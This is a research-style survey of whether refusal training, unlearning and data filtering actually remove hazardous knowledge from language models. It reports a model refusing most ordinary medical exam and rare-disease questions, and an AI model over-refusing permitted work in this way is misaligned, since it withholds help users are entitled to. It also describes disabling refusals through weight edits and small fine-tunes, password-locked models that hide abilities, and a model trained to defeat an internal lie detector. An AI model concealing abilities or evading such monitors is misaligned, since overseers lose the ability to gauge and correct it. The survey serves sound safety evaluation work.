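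In all three models, the late layers had the largest effects under every training method, but the components responsible varied. In Llama, the strongest component after supervised fine-tuning was a single attention head with an effect of −0.33, which worked against refusal. After training on reasoning, it was an MLP with an effect of +0.90, and after preference optimisation the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both gave every component tested a similar positive effect, between 0.24 and 0.47, while the effects after training on reasoning were much more uneven. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under every method.

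Preference optimisation gave the most reliable refusals overall. On a set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, the base version of Llama gave harmful answers to 56 per cent. The rate fell to 48 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 45 per cent after training on reasoning and 22 per cent after preference optimisation.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training should have three properties, and that none of the methods achieved them all:

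- refusal doesn't depend on a few fragile components;
- making the model safer doesn't damage its other abilities;
- developers can correct its safety behaviour with small, local changes.

Supervised fine-tuning left Llama's refusals dependent on a few attention heads. Preference optimisation spread refusal widely in Gemma, but the model refused too many harmless requests, and adjusting a single attention head made this worse. Models trained on reasoning were the easiest to correct, but they don't have all three properties, because their refusals relied heavily on a few MLPs. Their extra reasoning also means that every answer takes more computation, a drawback separate from the three properties.

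Nguyen and colleagues pushed the activity of fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models towards refusal and gave them 200 exam questions. Llama's score fell from 35.5 per cent to 16.5 per cent with a moderate push and to zero with a stronger one, while Gemma's stayed between 53 and 55 per cent. They conclude that safety and general ability partly overlap in Llama but are separate in Gemma. The Llama result is hard to interpret because a model pushed towards refusal may decline questions it could have answered, and Llama's score before the push was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

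The claim that the three properties conflict also goes further than the experiments, which cover three methods and three small models and exclude the kinds of reinforcement learning in which a model learns from its own new answers. The measurements are noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, it switched between refusing and complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The experiments do show that refusal training has no single internal effect, so a finding about one model's refusals may not hold for another model that refuses just as often.

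### Deeper and more varied changes

Other recent work also suggests that refusal is more complex than a thin layer with one switch. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals given because the task is beyond the model or the request is unclear. The different kinds still share a common core, which may be why a single direction worked so well for Arditi and colleagues. *Minionese* reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal.

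How much of a reply refusal training affects depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 2 further training that included 256 safety examples, many of them with replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. The resulting model differed from its base version well beyond the opening tokens. Under one kind of attack, its rate of harmful answers fell from 57 to 4.5 per cent, with only a slight loss of general helpfulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from preference optimisation in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one.

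A model's internal activity may register that a reply is becoming harmful even when the text gives no sign of it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an internal signal of harmfulness that becomes clearer as a harmful reply continues, although it is strong only at certain special tokens. Safety training may therefore have only a shallow effect on what a model writes, even though the model's internal recognition of harm goes much deeper.

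These are good reasons to stop describing all refusal training as adding a few words of apology to an unchanged model, but they aren't evidence that the capability has been removed. Training that makes harmful text less likely at the hundredth token is harder to get round than training that works only on the first, but a model that stops partway through a harmful answer may still have the knowledge to finish it.

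### Whether the knowledge survives

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of a model's knowledge before and after post-training. It also uses activation patching, but with pairs of true and false statements, such as two that place different cities in the same country. Swapping activity between the two statements maps where the model retrieves the fact. For Llama 3.1, the maps of the base and post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The direction in the model's activity that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same.

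Post-training changed the direction that represents refusal inside the model. When Du and colleagues added the fully post-trained model's own refusal direction to its activity, the model refused every harmless request in the test. When they added the base model's direction instead, it refused only 8 per cent. Post-training also greatly strengthened refusal, though the base model already refused 21 per cent of harmful requests.

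This fits the view that post-training changes refusal and leaves knowledge alone, with some qualifications. Activity copied from the post-trained model into the base model often failed to work, so post-training had also created new ways of representing facts. Even when a fact is found in the same place, its representation may have changed in other ways. And if refusal training deleted any knowledge, we would expect it to be the material the model learns to withhold, not facts about cities.

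With access to the weights, Arditi and colleagues could largely disable refusal without giving the models any harmful answers to learn from. The altered models did about as well as before on most tests of general ability. The largest Llama 3 model, for instance, scored 79.8 per cent on a broad exam, down from 79.9, and 90.8 per cent on school mathematics, down from 91.2. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because its questions come close to topics that models refuse. So disabling refusal can leave a model's general knowledge intact. These tests don't measure dangerous knowledge, though, and some harmful answers take no expertise to write, such as the paper's example of a defamatory article about a president.

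Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave small Llama and Qwen models 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from an existing multiple-choice benchmark. They asked each question both with the answer options and without them, repeating the open version 8 or 10 times to measure how often the model refused. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version. In that version, they did about as well on questions they usually refused in open form as on those they never refused.

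Epifantsev and colleagues found part of the reason in Llama. On open questions that Llama tended to refuse, the probability of a refusal built up gradually from around the 11th layer. On multiple-choice questions, the model settled on a letter by about the 18th layer, and the probability of a refusal never built up. When the researchers switched off the attention heads that contribute most to choosing the letter, that probability rose from under 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, although the effect is small and the evidence from Qwen is weaker.

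The model does no worse on the questions it refuses than on others, which suggests that refusal training didn't erase the knowledge behind them. It could have started with more knowledge of the refused topics and lost some of it, but that seems an unlikely coincidence across several subjects. Choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is much easier than writing out a working procedure, and models can sometimes do it without seeing the question. The experiment therefore shows that these models kept some hazardous knowledge, but not that they could give a poisoner a usable recipe.

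### What this means for the causal-basis standard

Refusal training changes a cause of the harmful output, the step from request to compliance. If the model's "disease" is its propensity to help, refusal training meets the causal-basis standard only to the extent that its refusals are reliable. Using adversarial prompts, Nguyen and colleagues found that reliability varies widely between methods.

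Changing that step isn't enough if the problem is the capability, because the evidence suggests that much of the knowledge remains. Arditi and colleagues stopped the refusals without supplying any of the withheld content, which comes close to satisfying Tugby's test for an internal mask. On Tugby's account, the original models were already disposed to do whatever the altered models could do.

This conclusion covers only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, most of them far smaller and all weaker than today's best. Larger models might store refusal and knowledge differently, and longer or more forceful training might damage the knowledge more. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would measure a hazardous skill in the same model before and after refusal training, under conditions that elicit the trained model's best performance.

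## What removal would mean and how to test for it

Suppose a developer ran the direct test, and the chemistry model scored no better than guessing after refusal training. The developer could say the skill was gone, and a critic could reply that nobody had looked hard enough for it. They might disagree about the evidence, but they might also mean different things by "gone".

### Four criteria

Someone who says that a model no longer has a capability could mean any of four things. They run roughly from weakest to strongest.

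1. The behavioural criterion: the behaviour no longer appears when people use or test the model in ordinary ways.
2. The prompting criterion: no prompt brings the behaviour back.
3. The internal criterion: nothing inside the model encodes what the behaviour requires.
4. The retraining criterion: the model matches one that never trained on the relevant data.

The refusal-trained chemistry model meets the behavioural criterion if it declines ordinary requests for the recipe. It meets the prompting criterion only if it refuses however the request is worded, and even then it may fail the internal criterion because the chemistry is still in its weights. A treatment that destroyed all knowledge of chemistry in the model could meet the internal criterion but fail the retraining one, because a model trained without the documents about weapons would still discuss ordinary chemistry sensibly.

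The prompting criterion needs a limit, because a prompt can itself supply the capability being tested. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model exhibits a capability if it produces good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the knowledge being tested.

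Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use a similar three-level scale in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and match each level to a threat. They think that suppressing outputs is enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but that dangerous knowledge calls for equivalence to a retrained model, which no method in their survey achieves. This standard seems too strict. A model that knew less chemistry than its retrained counterpart would fail the equivalence test, even though it would be no more useful to a poisoner.

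### Matching a model that never saw the data

Yoon and colleagues argue that only the retraining criterion deserves the name "machine unlearning". Yoon and colleagues start with a training dataset D and a forget set F, the part of D whose influence the developer wants to remove. The rest is the retain set, R. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. They therefore write Θ_S for the random model that results from training on a dataset S. An unlearning procedure takes the original model Θ_D and the forget set F, and returns a new model Θ′. It achieves exact unlearning if, for every choice of D and F,

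$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

Here 𝓛 denotes a probability distribution over the weights that a procedure might produce, not a loss. The equation requires unlearning and retraining to produce the same weights with the same probabilities, so nobody could tell from a finished model which procedure the developer had used.

Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so most researchers settle for an approximate version:

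$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Dist is some measure of the distance between the two distributions, and τ is the largest distance the developer will tolerate. One popular choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about the data behind it. It requires that, for every set A of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in A] + \delta$$

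and that the same holds with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the match. Let A be the models that can solve a certain problem, and suppose that retraining produces such a model 20 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, unlearning must then produce one between about 18 and 22 per cent of the time.

The approximate definition is only as demanding as Dist, which can compare either weights or behaviour. If Dist compares behaviour on a few hundred prompts, a model that hides the capability well enough could pass by imitating the retrained model on those prompts.

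Comparison with a retrained model is most useful for what Yoon and colleagues call derived capabilities, which are abilities that a model gained from the forget set but that extend beyond the examples in it. Suppose a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions taken without permission from a competitor's model. The model gets better at mathematics in general, and the company later has to make it unlearn the solutions. If testers pose only the problems from the stolen set, the model can pass by declining to answer. To find out whether it still benefits from the stolen data, testers need to see how well it solves other hard problems. If a model retrained without the data would be worse at these, a properly unlearned model has to be worse too, even if the company would rather keep the improvement.

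Yoon and colleagues argue for reserving the word "unlearning" because it implies a guarantee that most tests never check. Many papers measure success by how often a model fails to give the reference answer. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, whereas a retrained model would still get some answers right from its other knowledge. Methods that block answers therefore score best, and researchers get better at blocking. TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, includes a comparison with a retrained model, but several later papers left it out. Yoon and colleagues would call the other goals suppression, obfuscation, editing or alignment, depending on the method. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression. This classification is a poor guide to the outcome, since the paper's review found that methods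 meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it.

The best reply is that someone worried about weapons doesn't care which documents the model learned to make them from. If a model could work out the recipe from ordinary textbooks in the retain set, the retrained model would write it too, and a perfectly unlearned model would be just as dangerous. A model can therefore meet the retraining criterion and fail even the behavioural one. Yoon and colleagues accept this, but say that preventing a model from answering even when its remaining data would let it answer is a policy goal, which needs a different name. Yet "suppression" would be a poor name for a change that destroyed an ability, whichever data the model had learned it from.

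They think it is a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if researchers tie each one to a stated guarantee and a baseline, which seems sensible. They also don't expect anyone to retrain a frontier model for every paper. They would accept a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before training on the disputed data, if researchers said what it was a substitute for.

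### Ordinary benchmarks

An ordinary benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to a model and counts the correct answers. A high score on new questions is good evidence that the model has the capability. A low score is much harder to interpret, especially when the model refuses some of the questions. If it refuses a fraction r of them and gets a fraction a of the rest right, then

$$\text{raw score} = (1 - r)\,a$$

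A raw score of 80 per cent could come from a model that answers every question and gets a fifth of them wrong, or from one that refuses 17 per cent and gets nearly all the rest right.

The second case closely resembles what happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Fable 5 scored 79.7 per cent and the others scored between 94.3 and 96.0 per cent. Fable 5's refusals made it look as if it knew less medicine than the older models. It refused 222 questions and answered only 36 incorrectly, so it was right on 96.6 per cent of those it answered.

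The gap was far larger on RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses of rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. With refusals counted as failures, it ranked the correct disease first in 0.36 per cent of cases, compared with 21 to 28 per cent for the other models. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the refused cases in plainer language, it answered 104 of them and ranked the correct disease first in 39.4 per cent of those.

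The questions Fable 5 answered are not a random sample, so its accuracy on them may not match how it would have done on the questions it refused. On MedQA, 92 per cent of the refusals concerned preclinical basic science, which made up only 45 per cent of the questions it answered. The scores show only that its accuracy on the whole exam would have been between 79.7 per cent, if it had got every refused question wrong, and 97.2 per cent, if it had got them all right. The upper end is more likely, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. It would be fairer to compare the models only on the questions that Fable 5 answered.

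We also can't determine from the study what caused the refusals. Most of the refused responses on one specialist exam came back empty, which suggests that something blocked them before the model wrote anything. Another 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system blocked anyway, so the model was clearly able to address at least those questions. A separate filter or some other safeguard could have blocked the responses, and outsiders can't tell which.

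Testers should count refusals and wrong answers separately after any attempt at removal. Unlike a refusal, a wrong answer is some evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, unless the model is deliberately performing below its ability (sandbagging).

### Stronger elicitation

Testers can try to draw out a suppressed capability by rewording the questions, giving worked examples, taking the best of many attempts or fine-tuning the model on a few good answers. If this works, the model very probably had the capability, but if it fails, testers can't be sure whether the capability was absent or their methods were too weak.

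Greenblatt and colleagues checked the methods themselves on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. For example, they trained a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, knowing exactly how much there was to recover.

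Fine-tuning on good answers worked surprisingly well at restoring the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of it. A broad multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in others too, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked each subject with a different password.

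The method was less reliable when good answers weren't available. Demonstrations from a weaker model restored only part of the ability, no matter how many there were. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own correct answers, recovered most of the programming ability. It did poorly in mathematics when the model was imitating one so weak that there were few correct solutions to reward. This is a serious problem for tests of dangerous skills that human experts can't demonstrate.

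These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and a password is a very simple way to hide an ability. In real models, whether an ability appears may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that their training made the strong behaviour unusually prominent, which may have made it easier to recover. Their results show that a skilled tester can often find an ability that is there, but they don't show that an ability is absent when a tester finds nothing.

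Elicitation can also be so strong that it gets answers from a model that never learned them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examined a technique that gives the model specially optimised lists of numbers in addition to ordinary words. Other researchers had used it to recover supposedly unlearned text. Chen and colleagues tried it on facts about TOFU's fictitious authors and counted how many lists it took to get each answer. The average was 2.95 for a version of Llama 2 that had learned the facts, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for versions that had since gone through unlearning. It was only 3.07 for the original Llama 2, which had never seen the facts, so the similar counts before and after unlearning don't show that unlearning failed.

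The technique searches for an input that produces a chosen answer, so the tester has to know the answer beforehand and can end up supplying it through the input. Chen and colleagues even made models output more than 400 random characters that could not have been in any training data. Any strong elicitation method therefore needs a control model that definitely lacks the capability, because if the method "recovers" the capability there too, the method itself has supplied it.

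### Relearning

An invented example shows how to interpret a relearning test. A developer tries to remove a skill in chemical analysis from a model, and its score falls to the level of guessing. Further training on a fixed set of lessons brings the score up to 80 per cent in 50 steps. Another model of the same design, which nobody ever taught the skill, needs 10,000 steps of the same lessons to reach 80 per cent. The relearning ratio is

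$$\frac{10{,}000}{50} = 200$$

If the treatment had left the model as if it had never learned the skill, the ratio would be about 1. A ratio of 200 suggests that much of the skill survived. The 50 training steps can't explain the recovery by themselves, because the untaught model needed 10,000. The treated model must have started with something the untaught one lacked.

The treated model could relearn the skill quickly even if the treatment had erased it completely, because it might know a lot of general chemistry, be good at the necessary arithmetic, or be used to the form of the questions. To tell whether the skill survived or related knowledge sped up the learning, the developer needs a third model that learned all the related chemistry but never the skill. If this model takes 60 steps to learn the skill, the ratio of 200 is almost no evidence about whether the skill survived. If it takes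 8,000, related knowledge accounts for little of the difference, and the skill probably did survive. The retrained reference model is the natural choice for this comparison because it was trained on everything except the data in question.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small, 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from knowing biology. One model trained without the articles that a classifier had labelled as biology. A second also trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. When Shilov and colleagues then taught both models biology, the first needed 85 million tokens to reach the baseline level and the second needed 92 million. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a common unlearning method needed only 13 million.

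The ratio is about 7, so the unlearned model had probably kept much of its biology knowledge. Related knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference, because leaving out three neighbouring subjects added only 7 million tokens. The control is imperfect, since the classifier will have missed some biology, and a larger model might make better use of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

The ratio also depends on how testers train the models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that sentences with the same grammatical structure as the forgotten material bring it back more effectively than sentences on the same topic. It also finds that updating a small fraction of the weights can restore knowledge faster than updating all of them. Step counts therefore mean little unless testers train both models on the same data with the same method. The models should also start from similar scores.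 *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares treated models at checkpoints where they scored equally badly on the forgotten task, because a gain from 30 to 50 per cent is hard to compare with one from 45 to 50.

Testers can rule out simple re-teaching by training the model on some facts and testing it on others, as *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) does with real-world facts that don't overlap with the forgotten ones. *BLUR* (2025) finds that even training on dummy text such as "Lorem Ipsum", which can't teach the model any facts, can slightly improve its answers about the forgotten subject. But *BLUR* measures how many words an answer shares with the model's answer from before unlearning, so part of the improvement may only be a return to normal phrasing.

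Slow relearning can also mislead, because its speed depends partly on how firmly a capability is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues mention techniques that deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune, and a model treated this way might relearn slowly even though it had lost nothing. In a toy experiment, they also found that models locked from the beginning of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning, though the ability was present in both.

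### Reading internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for the knowledge directly. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique called the Concealed Information Test. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and looks for a distinctive internal response to the correct option.

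The method first needs some questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. From these it calculates a direction in the model's internal activity:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{q \in K} \left( x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq c} x_{q,j} \right)$$

K is the set of questions, k is the number of options for question q, and c is the correct option. The list of numbers x_{q,j} is the model's activity at the last token of option j. The direction w is the average difference between the model's activity at a correct option and at the wrong ones. For a new question, the method measures how far the activity at each option points along w, and takes the option with the highest value as the one the model recognises.

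Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method still identified the correct option 70 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 40 per cent on questions the models couldn't answer and 25 per cent for guessing. It also worked on two models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities, identifying the hidden answer 93 per cent of the time in a password-locked model and 90 per cent in one whose training had disrupted the internal activity behind its answers. But after an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the chosen subject, accuracy on one model fell from 85 to 39 per cent, close to the 35 per cent for questions it couldn't answer even before unlearning.

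Dingeto counts an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without any change to the weights, and as erased if none can, even though further training might restore it. This matches the prompting criterion, and the internal measurements provide a separate check on whether the ability is concealed or erased. Under this definition, refusal training conceals a capability if rewording the request can get round it.

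A high reading is strong evidence that the model still has the knowledge, partly because the model seems to use what the method detects. When Dingeto added the direction w to a model's activity at a wrong option, the model chose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. But a high reading, like a high score on any multiple-choice test, doesn't show that a model could write out a whole procedure.

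A low reading is weaker evidence. The method can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, so a tester needs the original model for comparison. Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the method, and its readings fell to the level for questions with unknown answers, although it still answered 71 per cent of questions correctly when given its trigger.

The result can also depend on how the internal activity is read. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a small decoder for each layer of several unlearned models. A decoder turns internal activity into words, so it can produce an answer without a list of options. They trained the decoders on 80 per cent of the questions about the forgotten material and tested them on the rest. In one case, models that gave the wrong year for a celebrity's stag party still had the right year, 2005,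 in a late layer. For dangerous biology, the decoders recovered a good deal of the knowledge from a model treated with RMU, the method that had passed Dingeto's test.

They also proved that a model's outputs can reveal nothing about a fact that its internal activity still carries. Let S be the sensitive content, R the activity in the final hidden layer, C the preceding text and Z the next token. I(S;R) is the mutual information between S and R, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Under certain assumptions about random variation in the activity,

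$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here μ_S is the average shift in activity that the sensitive content causes in some direction. N(μ_S) and Var(μ_S) both measure how much that shift varies with the content. τ² is the amount of random variation in the same direction, and ε is how strongly the model's last step, which turns activity into words, reacts to movement in that direction. If N(μ_S) is three times τ², the activity holds at least one bit about S, enough to settle a yes-or-no question. If ε is also zero, the next token reveals none of that information. Training could therefore stop a model's output from revealing anything about S by changing only the last step. The proof shows that this is possible, but experiments such as the ones with decoders are needed to determine whether a given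 method does it.

The two studies' results on RMU differ partly because their methods detect different things. Dingeto's method tests for a single direction that separates right options from wrong ones, and RMU may destroy that direction but leave the information in a form that only a more flexible decoder can use. A third study, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), is closer to Dingeto's result, finding less remaining knowledge after RMU than after the other methods it tests. It finds almost none in a retrained model.

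Any reading of internal activity can miss knowledge in a form it isn't designed to detect, so a low reading never proves that the internal criterion has been met. More flexible decoders miss less, but they are also more able to learn the answers during their own training or guess them from patterns in the questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues reduce this risk by testing on questions the decoders haven't seen. Running the same decoders on a model retrained without the material would show how much they can produce when the model lacks the knowledge.

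## Whether unlearning and filtered training data remove capabilities

Unlearning and data filtering both target the knowledge that refusal training mostly leaves in place, so they are the obvious choices for a developer who doesn't want the chemistry model to know about weapons. Filtering has a much better record than unlearning, but it requires training a new model, and that model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

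### How the unlearning methods work

Unlearning methods train the model on the forget set, and usually on a retain set as well. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training backwards. It adjusts the weights to make this quantity as low as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

F is the forget set, x is a prompt, y is its continuation, and 𝔼 is the average over F. Pretraining makes such continuations more probable, and gradient ascent makes them less so. The logarithm has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps lowering their probability after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can wreck the model's other abilities. Developers often add a term that rewards good performance on the retain set.

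Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less hard as the model moves away from the original. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where π_ref is the original model's probability, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Let r be the new probability of an answer divided by the old one. The push on its log-probability then works out as 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, the push is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. Gradient ascent would still be pushing with a strength of 1.

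Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. At a chosen layer, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here h_θ(x) is the layer's activity on text x, and h_ref(x) is the same layer's activity in the original model. The direction u is random but fixed, c sets its length, and α sets the weight given to the retain set R. The first term moves the activity on dangerous text towards one meaningless point, so later layers receive little usable information. The second keeps the activity on other text close to what it was in the original model.

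Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that many researchers now use to test for hazardous knowledge. The questions are fairly harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. For example, one asks what attributes a bioterrorist's agent needs to be effective. Some are also easy to guess. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

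Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, because these methods try to reverse the effect of training on the forget set. They classify RMU as suppression, along with training a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten material, which amounts to refusal training.

### What unlearned models still know

Gradient ascent often fails to remove the knowledge it targets. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, an unlearned model may invent an answer to a full question but give the right one when given only part of it. Ren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adversarial prompts recovered 54 per cent of the forgotten knowledge without access to the weights.

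Ren and colleagues' review includes evidence about how a model represents authors it was trained to forget. Since all of TOFU's authors are invented in the same way, a model that had forgotten some of them should represent them like authors it had never seen. After gradient ascent, the model still represented the authors it was supposed to remember much like unseen ones, but it represented the forgotten authors differently. Adding a question about a forgotten author to an ordinary question also made the model worse at answering the ordinary one. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model treats the forgotten material as a signal to perform badly. This resembles the effect of refusal training, except that the model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing.

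Two 2024 papers argued that further training can undo unlearning. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and found that other, independent facts came back too. Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, trained a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten examples unrelated to hazardous topics. According to Shankar and colleagues, this restored most of the model's hazardous capabilities, and the paper concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than safety fine-tuning.

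Unlearning has the same weakness in much newer and larger models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. RMU lowered the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2 per cent to 44.1 per cent, about the score from always choosing the longest answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the score rose back to 78.3 per cent. That much text could have taught the model some biology, so this is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived RMU than recovery after fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. Still, it shows that RMU's effect may not last through routine changes to a model.

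Reisizadeh and colleagues, in their study from September 2026, looked for the knowledge inside unlearned models without training it back. Their proof that a model can carry a fact its output never reveals depends on the network's last step, which multiplies the activity by a matrix W to give each possible next token a score. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. How strongly the output reacts to movement along a direction v is therefore

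$$\varepsilon = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_i\,\big|(Wv)_i - \lambda\big|$$

Suppose there are only three tokens. If a step along v raises their scores by 3, 3 and 3, then λ = 3 gives ε = 0, and nobody could detect the step from the output. If it raises them by 3, 3 and 5, the best λ is 4 and ε is 1. In the proof, ε limits how much the next token can reveal about the sensitive content. This limit depends on W, but the amount of sensitive content held in the activity does not.

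Their experiments suggest that real unlearning methods often clean up a model's output but leave much of the content inside it. They tested models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on TOFU, WMDP's biology questions and a benchmark of news articles. Almost every method, at its best, produced outputs that looked clean, but decoders trained on the model's internal activity still recovered a good deal of the content. On the news articles, for example, NPO nearly stopped a model from reproducing the text, cutting the overlap between its continuation and the real one from 56.3 to 0.3 on a scale of 100.

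A little further training on some of the forgotten articles brought the overlap back to 41.5. Part of that increase was probably re-teaching, because a model treated with a variant of NPO ended up at 78.9, higher than before the unlearning. The decoders are better evidence, since they were tested on new questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues also designed an unlearning method that trains the model to defeat such decoders. It held up better than the other methods, with an overlap of 26.8 after the same further training, but that is still a lot of text for a model to recover.

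### Why the verdicts on RMU conflict

Dingeto concludes that RMU erases knowledge, while Łucki et al. and Reisizadeh et al. conclude that it hides it. Much of the disagreement is about what "erase" means. Dingeto applies the prompting criterion, Reisizadeh et al. apply the internal criterion, and Łucki et al. test whether the knowledge stays gone after more training. A model could pass Dingeto's test and fail the other two, so all three conclusions could be correct.

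The studies also report conflicting findings. All the evidence for erasure comes from multiple-choice questions, and it is weaker for some models than for others. In a version of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, Dingeto's method still identified the right option 46 per cent of the time after RMU, down from 91 per cent but well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When Reisizadeh and colleagues studied the same model with decoders that write out an answer, RMU leaked more than NPO, although it had looked better on the multiple-choice test.

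RMU may not even meet Dingeto's criterion on TOFU. Reisizadeh and colleagues had a small model answer each question 64 times and scored how much of the material targeted for unlearning leaked. The model treated with RMU scored 96.7, compared with 84.3 for the original. Asking a question repeatedly doesn't change the weights, so this counts as recovery by Dingeto's definition, at least for facts about invented authors.

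The ten unrelated examples matter most for the causal-basis standard because they could not have taught the model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. RMU acts deeper in the network than refusal training and is harder to bypass with a prompt, but it is still better described as suppression.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A model trained without the dangerous documents automatically meets the retraining criterion, except for any documents the filter missed. To test how well this works in practice, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, aiming to prevent them from learning the kind of biology that WMDP covers.

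1. They had a larger model draw up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology.
2. A simple text search flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.
3. The stronger filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining collection. In the last stage of training, a weaker version passed flagged documents to a small classifier and removed only those that it judged dangerous.

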